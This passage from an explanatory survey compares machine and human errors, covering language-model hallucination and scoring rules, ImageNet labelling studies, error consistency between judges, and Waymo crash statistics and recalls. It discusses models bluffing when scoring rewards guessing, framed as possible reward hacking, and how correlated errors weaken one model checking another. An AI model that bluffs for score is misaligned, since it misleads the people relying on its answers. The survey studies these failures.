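Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations are inevitable only for models fresh from pretraining, though many people have concluded from results like the inequality that no language model can avoid them. The inequality allows for a model that abstains. They describe a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it can hold only a very limited conversation.

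Models can also look things up, and Kalai and colleagues accept that this reduces hallucinations. But a search may find nothing, and a test that gives points only for right answers then still rewards guessing. Searching also doesn't help a model count letters, and some facts can't be found at all, such as the birthday of a person who has never published it.

The claim about scoring is harder to settle. Kalai and colleagues attribute guessing to two causes, that the model can't retrieve the fact and that it gains by answering anyway, but *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that they don't separate the two experimentally. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but the honest reply to each would be different.

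*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that the usual grading favours guessing but lists other causes of overconfidence. When developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, the ratings reward a confident tone whether or not the answer is right. Further training also often makes the model's probabilities more extreme, so it looks more certain than it should.

Kalai and colleagues mention many such causes themselves. They reply that effective remedies already exist, and that developers have little reason to adopt one that lowers their headline scores. The consistency check is good evidence for this. OpenAI is more cautious, writing that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage guessing.

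The overconfidence at penalties of 3 and 9 suggests that changing how tests are scored will not be enough by itself. Those models were given the scoring rule and still answered too often. Earlier training on right-or-wrong scores may have taught them to, or they may be poor at estimating their own chance of being right, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI. Public leaderboards put pressure on OpenAI, but they don't prevent it from penalising wrong answers in its own training.

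The paper acknowledges that open rubrics are artificial, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering. Sorting replies into right, wrong and unanswered is also crude. For example, "some time in the autumn" would have been a true and fairly useful answer to the question about Kalai's birthday.

### What better models have changed

Language models have improved rapidly on a test that penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test, which has 6,000 questions on subjects including law, health and software. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In November 2025 the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. On later versions of the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 33 and then GPT-6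 Astra scored 44.

In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the highest score is 54, for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy but comes third on the main score. The company's published figures are enough to work out roughly how each model's answers divide:

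| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused or partly right | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

(The first row adds up to 101 because of rounding.) With a penalty of 3 instead of 1, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2 for the same answers. Somebody who can check every answer might prefer Fable 5.1, but Carbon would probably be safer for anyone who can't.

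Artificial Analysis also publishes an easily misread "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on an earlier version of the leaderboard, at 57 per cent, but its main score was 20, so it gave wrong answers to 37 per cent of the questions. Since it failed to answer 43 per cent correctly, its hallucination rate was 37/43, or 86 per cent. Most of its answers were right, but it seldom declined to answer when it should have.

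A model can get a very low rate by refusing nearly everything. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on one earlier leaderboard, at 1 per cent. OpenAI had made a related point using the example of a question in Māori. A model with no Māori can easily decline to answer, while one with a little has to work out whether it has enough.

Companies' own tests also show both progress and remaining errors. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model got 60.1 per cent of a set of difficult questions right without searching the web, compared with 41 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was unsure about 12.9 per cent, which leaves 27 per cent wrong. Newer models do not always hallucinate less. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Claude Opus 5 as more prone to hallucination than the earlier Claude Fable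 5.

Greater capability has both reduced these errors and moved them to harder questions. On the same questions, the best models now give many more right answers for each wrong one. But testers keep replacing the questions that models can already answer, and the facts that remain difficult are probably the rare ones, which appear once or never in a model's training data. Knowing more facts doesn't by itself make a model decline to answer when it doesn't know, as GPT-5.5 showed.

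### People who bluff

People also invent answers. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students, who guess on multiple-choice exams and bluff on written ones when a blank earns nothing. Several Indian entrance exams discourage this by penalizing wrong answers, as the American SAT used to. Students know the rule beforehand and can decide when a guess is worthwhile, which is where the idea of an open rubric comes from.

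People also bluff outside exams. Those who passed on the tank story supplied a decade, a country and a kind of weather, though no record supports any of these details. People can also give confident wrong answers without bluffing. Those who answer "yolk" in Reason's children's game, for example, are presumably not trying to deceive anyone.

Kalai and colleagues argue that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, where making up an answer, such as someone's birthday, soon leads to embarrassment, while language models are always taking an exam. That is plausible, but they tested no people, so their experiments can't show whether people would also have guessed too often.

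Existing comparisons of accuracy don't show this either. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult questions, experts with doctorates get 65 per cent right, and skilled people from other fields get 34 per cent even with access to the web. The test gives no credit for leaving a question blank, so the scores don't show how many wrong answers were guesses and how many the experts believed. A fairer test would give people and models the same questions, announce the same penalty for wrong answers to both, and ask how sure they were before revealing the answers.

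## Image recognition and whether machines and people fail on the same items

Researchers have tested people and image-recognition programs on the same pictures and compared their errors on each one. Most of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million photographs that online workers sorted into more than 20,000 categories. From 2010, a yearly competition used about 1.2 million of these photographs in 1,000 categories, including bagels, cowboy boots and more than 100 breeds of dog. Teams could train their programs on these photographs and then tested them on others. A program could name five categories for each picture and was counted as right if one of them matched the picture's label. The winners' error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 6.7 per cent in 2014 (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026).

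### One man against GoogLeNet

The organisers also tested how well a person would do, as described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy (annotator A1 in the paper) practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 more. His screen showed all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures of each. He got 5.1 per cent wrong, while GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, got 6.8 per cent of the same pictures wrong. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100 pictures, got 12.0 per cent of 258 wrong.

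The organisers then looked at why Karpathy and GoogLeNet had failed. The main causes were:

| Cause | Karpathy (76 errors) | GoogLeNet (102 errors) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confused similar breeds or species | 28 | 7 |
| Did not think of the right category | 18 | not applicable |
| Several objects in the picture | 12 | 24 |
| Had seen too few examples | 4 | not applicable |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
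| Photo filter that distorts the colours | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or similar | 0 | 6 |

GoogLeNet had trouble with things people find easy, such as recognizing sunglasses on a standing person. People can use the rest of the scene to guess that a few feathers near somebody's hand belong to a quill. Karpathy had more trouble with dogs, monkeys and birds, and with remembering what was on the list. More practice would probably have helped him with both.

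In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a network with an error rate of 4.94 per cent, and claimed to be the first published work to beat the human figure of 5.1 per cent. (*Introduction to Computer Vision* credits ResNet, which won that year's competition with 3.57 per cent, but ResNet came later.) The human figure was one man's score on 1,500 pictures, and chance alone could move it by about one percentage point either way, so the 0.16-point gap means very little. The paper also warned that its result did not show that machines were better than people at recognising objects in general.

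### A longer test with five people

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, repeated the comparison with more people and better labels. They objected to the competition's scoring because allowing five guesses makes some pictures trivial to classify. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so anyone who recognizes a turtle can guess all five. But allowing only one guess is too strict if each picture has only one official label. One wedding photograph was labeled "picket fence", though the gown and bow tie were much more prominent.

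Three of the researchers therefore reviewed 182,597 answers from 72 networks to decide which fitted the pictures. They found that 18.2 per cent of the original test pictures they checked had more than one right answer. The team also wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a dog-show judge. Five of the researchers then trained for about two months and labelled 2,000 pictures, giving one answer for each.

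Half of these pictures came from the original ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that other researchers collected by closely following the original procedure.

| | Right on ImageNet | Right on ImageNetV2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best person | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| Least accurate person | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Best network | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| ResNet-50, a standard network | 84.2% | 75.7% |

All five people beat the networks of early 2015 by 3 to 9 points, so the claim that machines had overtaken people was probably premature. The people also scored almost the same on the new pictures as on the old ones, although they had practised only on old ones. Every network did worse on the new pictures because of distribution shift, even though these were meant to be just like the old ones.

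The people had an advantage, because three of the five had helped decide which answers were right. Those three waited six months before starting their training, in case they remembered any of the answers. But the best score came from someone who had not seen the test pictures before, so memory can't explain the whole result.

Networks had at least caught up by 2022. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, scored two newer networks and the best person from the 2020 study on the same 1,000 pictures:

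| | All pictures | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Best person | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

The person was still slightly ahead on objects, but by only about one picture.

### Right answers that counted as wrong

Vasudevan and colleagues also examined all 676 mistakes that ViT-3B had apparently made on a set of about 20,000 pictures. A panel of five found that 298 of them, or 44 per cent, were not clearly mistakes, because the network's answer was right, the picture was unclear, or the label was faulty. In one case, the network had classified what looked like an ordinary yellow car as a taxi. The panel recognised a bridge in the background, worked out which city it was in, and found that taxis there looked just like this one.

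That left 378 mistakes. In 64 per cent of them, the network had confused two similar things, such as a wall clock and a sundial. In another 14 per cent, the picture showed something that was not on the list, and the network chose the closest label that was, such as "hamster" for a chinchilla. About 14 per cent seemed to come from spurious correlations. For example, the network labelled one picture "dishwasher" although it showed no dishwasher. Eight of the ten most similar training pictures showed cluttered dishes with no machine in view, so the network had apparently learned a shortcut, as the X-ray classifiers had.

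The panel thought that about 41 per cent of the 378 mistakes would be obvious to anyone who knew the categories. In one, the network mistook a picture of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. So a network can make fewer mistakes than the best person tested and still make some that hardly any person would.

This kind of review tends to favour the network, because the panel looked only at answers that didn't match the label. If the network's answer matched a wrong label, nobody checked it.

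### Errors in the answers

Estimates of the share of ImageNet labels that are wrong have risen sharply. The organisers put the share at about 0.3 per cent in 2014, after finding roughly five wrong labels among Karpathy's 1,500 pictures. Northcutt and colleagues (2021) estimated 5.83 per cent. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, estimated about 12 per cent, and found that 3.8 per cent of the pictures show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. These studies used different pictures and methods, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but people clearly found more errors when they checked more closely.

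With the new labels, the accuracy of networks trained on ImageNet rises by at most 1.2 per cent, while language models that can process pictures gain 5 to 6 per cent. A likely reason is that the ImageNet networks had learned the habits of its labellers, including some of their mistakes, which the old test counted as correct.

Vasudevan and colleagues also found 797 test pictures that were in the training data under a different label. Such duplicates would normally count as data leakage, but a network that memorised these would have got them wrong. ImageNet's makers had apparently removed duplicates within each category but not between categories.

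Wrong labels account for a larger share of a network's recorded errors as the network improves. Suppose 60 of 1,000 test pictures have a wrong label. A network that recognises 95 per cent of objects will fail on 47 of the 940 correctly labelled pictures. Nearly all of the 60 will also be recorded as errors, usually because the network's answer was right. More than half of its recorded errors therefore come from wrong labels. If the network improves to 99 per cent, it fails on about nine of the 940, and wrong labels account for nearly nine tenths of its recorded errors.

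For the same reason, a test built from pictures that networks get wrong will accumulate wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36 per cent of the pictures in one such test, ImageNet-Hard, are mislabelled, though a good part of that figure depends on one annotator's judgement.

Tests written by experts have similar problems. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that people had already checked once. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported on a review of 138 problems from the set that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Some tests rejected working solutions because the code was not written in one particular way. The 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI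 picked problems that a good model had failed, but the 82 problems alone mean that at least 16 per cent of the 500 are faulty. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but in July its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, dealt with errors in 42 per cent of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, so it is not surprising that the people who vetted them missed errors.

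### Measuring whether two judges fail together

A person and a network with the same accuracy may fail on the same pictures or on completely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure this with *error consistency*, written κ (kappa):

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two judges agree on an item when both are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is how often they would agree if their errors were independent. A κ of 0 means they fail together no more often than by chance, and a κ of 1 means they always fail on the same items.

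Suppose two judges are each right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of items and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent, so expected agreement is 0.82. If they actually agree on 94 per cent, κ is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. On the other 6 per cent, exactly one judge is wrong, and since they are equally accurate, each is wrong alone on 3 per cent. Each is wrong on 10 per cent in total, so both are wrong on 7 per cent, seven times as many as with independent errors.

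Geirhos and colleagues used pictures that both people and networks often get wrong. Some were silhouettes or line drawings, and others combined the shape of one thing with the surface texture of another. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, and the researchers compared their answers with those of networks trained on ImageNet. On the pictures with mixed shape and texture, κ averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and the network ResNet-50. It was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual system.

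The network modelled on the brain made almost the same errors as an ordinary network, and its errors hardly resembled people's. The two networks with the highest κ, 0.793, had very different designs, one with 18 layers and the other with 121. An earlier study of the same pictures found that networks trained on ImageNet rely too much on texture, which may partly explain these results.

People and networks don't always differ this much. In Karpathy's test, which used ordinary photographs, he and GoogLeNet both failed on 30 of the 1,500 pictures. Independent errors would have produced about five shared failures, so κ works out at about 0.30. For Karpathy and the second annotator, it is about 0.23 on the 204 pictures they both labelled. These figures are rough, and faults in the test probably raise them, because a wrong label can make two judges fail together even when both have recognised the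 object. The two annotators failed together on only five pictures, and the organisers thought two of those were mislabelled.

### What a second opinion is worth

A second opinion helps when the second judge is right about something that the first got wrong. If two judges each have an error rate of *e*, then

share of items that both get wrong = *e*² + κ × *e* × (1 − *e*)

The table applies this to 1,000 items and judges who each get 100 of them wrong. Its κ values come from the pictures with mixed shape and texture, so it only illustrates how much the choice of second judge can matter.

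| Pair of judges | κ | Both wrong | First judge's errors that the second gets right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent errors | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 | 16 | 84 |
| Two people | 0.331 | 40 | 60 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 | 74 | 26 |

Based on these figures, people and networks should check each other's answers. Using a second network to check the first would leave about three quarters of the errors uncorrected, and when the two networks agreed on a wrong answer, people would be more confident in it.

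When the judges disagree, somebody still has to find out which of them is right. κ also doesn't measure which wrong answer each judge gave. If one calls a wolf a husky and the other calls it a fox, both are wrong, but somebody would still notice that they disagree. With yes-or-no questions, two judges who are both wrong always give the same answer.

Vasudevan and colleagues' figures suggest that later image networks also share many errors. Greedy Soups corrected 209 of ViT-3B's 378 mistakes, but it gave the same wrong answer as ViT-3B on about 140 of the other 169. If the two networks' errors had been independent, Greedy Soups would have failed on only about seven of the 378. Some pictures are hard, which would produce part of this overlap. Vasudevan and colleagues also cite studies in which training on larger and more varied datasets made networks' mistakes more diverse.

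### Language models that make the same errors

Companies increasingly use one language model to check another, so it matters whether the two make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and Goel and colleagues' *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both examine this. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites them as evidence that models' errors become highly aligned as the models get larger and more capable.

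This can cancel out much of the benefit of better models. Suppose two older models each get 20 per cent of questions wrong, with a κ of 0.2. By the formula above, both are wrong on 7.2 per cent. Two newer models each get only 10 per cent wrong, but their κ is 0.7, so both are wrong on 7.3 per cent. Each model makes half as many errors as before, yet just as many get past the pair of them. (These numbers are invented.)

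A high κ doesn't show why two models fail on the same items. They may have learned the same falsehoods from the same web pages, or the questions may be hard for everyone. Errors in the answer key would also raise κ.

### Systematic and random errors

Comparing a single model's answers to the same question can also reveal errors. DeepSeek-V3 gave a different date each time it was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, which exposed its error. But asking more people what the white of an egg is called wouldn't reveal the mistake, because most of them give the same wrong answer.

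Statisticians separate these two kinds of error as *variance* and *bias*. Suppose a bag holds 500 grams of flour. One kitchen scale always shows 520 grams, while another shows 480 half the time and 520 the other half. Both are always 20 grams out, so the average squared error is 400 for each. The error of the first scale is all bias, and no number of repeated weighings will remove it. The error of the second is all variance, and the average of many weighings will be close to 500. In general,

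error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues used this to study language models. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and calculated what share of its error was variance, which they call *error-incoherence*. This share would be 0 for the first scale and 1 for the second. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025, and the tasks included answering science questions and fixing software.

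The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Hard questions usually take longer, which could explain this, so the team compared answers to the same question that used more reasoning than usual with those that used less. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in the answers with more reasoning, although accuracy was about the same in both groups.

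The effect of model size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors of both kinds. As the models grew, the share of error due to variance fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, though the team describes the trend on the hardest questions as noisy.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that very capable AI systems working on hard tasks are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Several people on the forum LessWrong thought that this went too far. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the paper's definition of incoherence is uninteresting and that Hägele and colleagues switch between it and the everyday meaning of the word. For example, if a model's squared bias falls from 30 to 5 and its variance from 10 to 5, variance's share of the total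 rises from 25 to 50 per cent. The model has become more incoherent by the paper's definition, although its answers now vary less. A later version of the paper uses the term "error-incoherence", which is harder to misread.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the results would also fit an explanation unrelated to the models, so they can't support the conclusion. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that it mixes at least three kinds of failure, each needing a different remedy.

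One critic asked whether a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 should be reassuring. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that he thought this would be a much better position to be in. He added that he trusts simple measurements more than thought experiments about how very capable systems will behave.

The critics seem right that the conclusion goes further than the evidence. Bias can only be measured against a known right answer, and Hägele and colleagues chose tasks where they believed the training goal was not seriously wrong. When the goal is wrong, as it was for Karl Sims's falling towers, a better system may pursue it more consistently, which they say worries them too. But the narrower finding, that errors vary more in longer tasks, held up across several models and kinds of task.

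Distinguishing bias from variance also has a practical use, because repetition reduces only variance. The team asked o4-mini the same science questions 320 times and averaged its answers in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, while the bias did not change. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check has the same limit, because it misses a wrong answer that the model repeats.

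Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is often impractical for a system that acts in the world, because it usually can't return to where it started and try again.

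## Driverless cars and human drivers: what the crash counts show

A driverless car acts in the physical world, where it can't undo a mistake. It is also one of the few AI systems that do a human job in public and whose failures the law requires someone to report. American operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and the police have long kept records of crashes by human drivers.

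Driverless cars combine learned systems with hand-written rules. In most designs, neural networks detect other road users in data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and predict where they will go. Engineers usually program fixed rules, such as obeying the speed limit, and the software that chooses the car's path may use both methods. Companies publish few details, so outsiders often can't tell which part caused an error.

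Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo publishes the number of miles its cars drive, a figure needed to calculate a crash rate.

### How Waymo builds a human benchmark

In 2025 Kusano and colleagues published a peer-reviewed comparison of human drivers with Waymo's cars over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo still uses their method for the figures on its safety website. It has four steps:

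1. Take police crash records and official mileage for the places where Waymo operates. Keep only passenger vehicles, and leave out freeways.
2. Count the vehicles in crashes instead of the crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A Waymo car that crashes after 100 miles has done no worse than they did.
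3. Add injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, which NHTSA puts at 32 per cent of the total. If the police recorded 68, the benchmark counts 100.
4. Give more weight to the parts of a city where Waymo drives most. Suppose people have two injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six in the centre. If Waymo does three quarters of its driving in the centre, the benchmark is five.

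The study counted every crash, whoever was at fault. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections than the benchmark, 92 per cent fewer with pedestrians, and 82 per cent fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the study found an 85 per cent reduction in suspected serious injuries.

By the end of June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles and been in about 180 injury crashes, 82 per cent fewer than the roughly 1,020 the benchmark predicts.

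| Type of injury crash | Expected from people | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| One vehicle alone | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| One vehicle behind another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The ranges in the table come from Waymo's crash counts. Seven pedestrian crashes are consistent with a true average of 2.8 to 14.4 over this distance, and dividing those numbers by 93 gives the range shown. The range accounts for chance variation in the crash count, but not for errors in the benchmark.

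The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, probably because a car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind. These crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total.

### A count by outsiders

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, checked the comparison by removing the driverless-car crashes that people wouldn't have reported, instead of adding the crashes that people don't report. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers.

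The three researchers read reports on 736 crashes involving cars from all operators between July 2021 and December 2024. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, setting aside the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo car without a human driver, over about 50 million miles.

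Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people driving in the same areas, a rate 68 per cent lower (95 per cent interval 60 to 75 per cent). Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than people did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than into the back of cars driven by people, but that difference could be due to chance.

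Some of the crash counts are too small to be useful. The study found a slightly higher rate of crashes with cyclists for Waymo than for human drivers, but that finding is based on three crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times it.

The two studies differ most on how often people crash in San Francisco:

| City | Human injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's benchmark | The same, Teoh and colleagues | Waymo's reduction, own figures | Waymo's reduction, Teoh and colleagues |
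| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 71% | 81% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 65% | 77% |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 90% | 76% |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes is enough to explain the gap between the two human rates. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark would still be more than three times Teoh and colleagues' rate without that correction. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the crowded streets where its cars drive. This weighting is reasonable, but the 90 per cent figure depends heavily on it. When Teoh and colleagues counted all reportable crashes in San Francisco, including those without injuries, Waymo's rate was only 35 per cent lower than the human rate.

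Still, its cars had far fewer injury crashes than people in all three cities by either method. (Teoh and colleagues' injury figures are rough, since they counted only 14 for Waymo altogether.)

Other operators are harder to judge because they publish little or no mileage. Teoh and colleagues found 41 reportable crashes by driverless cars from Cruise, which General Motors owned, but couldn't calculate a crash rate. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types for every operator that reports to NHTSA. But this method can't show who crashes more, because an operator with a small share of intersection crashes may have few of them or may have many crashes of other types.

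### Objections to the comparison

Waymo employs most of the people behind its studies. It responds that journals have reviewed the method and that anyone can download the crash list and mileage and repeat the calculation. Outsiders can therefore check the arithmetic and the choice of benchmark, but they still have to trust Waymo's mileage, as Teoh and colleagues did.

Liability insurance claims provide a partly separate check on the crash counts, and they also give some indication of who was at fault. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared these claims for Waymo's cars with those for human drivers. Waymo reports that over 3.8 million miles, its cars had 76 per cent fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. Over 25 million miles, they had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims.

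Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a complaint that the comparison sets new cars full of sensors against a human fleet with many old cars, and so mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Swiss Re's larger study also compared Waymo with people driving cars from 2018 to 2021, and the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, only slightly smaller than those against human drivers overall. According to Waymo, emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes. That would cut the total by roughly an eighth, so it can't explain a drop of four fifths.

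The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the Waymo cities it covers gets much snow. Waymo says the human drivers in the benchmark face similar weather because they drive in the same places. That makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how the cars would do in a snowy winter. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, because the official mileage is an annual average.

The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo and Teoh and colleagues both defend including them because the comparison is meant to show what happens when these cars replace driving as it is now. Nobody records how many miles people drive sober and alert, so a crash rate for such drivers is hard to calculate. If careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would be 64 per cent lower than theirs, compared with 82 per cent lower than the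 average. To beat Waymo, they would need a rate below 18 per cent of the average. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober friend should therefore expect a smaller benefit than the 82 per cent figure suggests, though probably still some.

Empty cars explain some of the reduction in injuries. Waymo's car had nobody inside in 31 of its 64 reportable crashes, and only 19 per cent of those 31 involved a known or possible injury, compared with 45 per cent when somebody was aboard. But empty cars can't explain the reduction in airbag deployments. Waymo points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is sitting behind them, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened were also 82 per cent below the benchmark.

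### Why deaths take so long to count

Deaths are the hardest outcome to compare because people kill each other so rarely per mile. The RAND Corporation's Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), asked how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they were at least as safe as people. The American rate they used was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or 0.0000000109 per mile. If a fleet has exactly this rate, then

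chance of no deaths in *n* miles = (1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ

The chance falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 275 million. A fleet that drives this many miles without a death has therefore shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to do this. If there is one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are modestly safer than human drivers takes much more driving, up to hundreds of billions of miles by Kalra and Paddock's estimates.

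Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, just short of the 275 million that the calculation requires. Infobae notes that this was 50 million more than in the company's previous report, so the fleet must have passed 275 million soon afterwards. But the calculation also requires that nobody died. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, and says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

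Teoh and colleagues found no reported deaths in crashes involving driverless cars up to the end of 2024, but this is weak evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. At the human rate in their data, we would expect 1.1 vehicles in fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of having none.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they allow a clearer comparison. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody, compared with the benchmark's prediction of about 58. Even allowing for chance, that is a reduction of at least 85 per cent.

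All these calculations treat the fleet as one unchanging driver. In a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the engineer Lorenzo Strigini spelled out the assumption that the system and the way people use it must stay the same. Waymo, which replaces its software regularly, defends pooling miles from different versions because researchers did the same for earlier safety equipment, and because splitting the miles up would leave too few crashes to analyse. Both points are fair, but a hundred million safe miles with last year's software are weaker evidence about a new release than about that software.

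### The cars that drove past school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop when a school bus extends its stop sign and flashes its red lights, because children may be about to cross. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for these buses but then driving on while the lights were still flashing.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, explains how this happened. The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses, and it had not caused this problem around school buses. Then a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, so it moved off. The report doesn't specify whether the new prediction method was learned. As with Anthropic's compiler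 bug, a change in one part of the system exposed a fault in another.

The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed a formal recall in December, after the cars had been fixed. No cars had to be brought in, because a recall for a software fault can be carried out by sending an update. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions caused by the fault.

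The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 incidents by then. In one, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), a pupil had just walked in front of the car and was still crossing the road. Waymo's safety chief said that the updated cars were better than human drivers around school buses, but he gave no figures in his statement.

People also drive past stopped school buses, and may do so because they are in a hurry, don't notice the bus or don't know the rule. But a competent driver who saw the bus and correctly stopped for it would know why it had stopped, so it would be odd for her to drive off because she thought she was in its way. Nobody was hit in these incidents, so they don't add to the crash counts. The robotics researcher Philip Koopman similarly complains in Infobae that a company's overall safety figures can make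 rare situations, traffic jams and small incidents seem less important.

Other recalls followed in 2026, most of them also for situations that a human driver would usually recognise:

- In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads (Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*).
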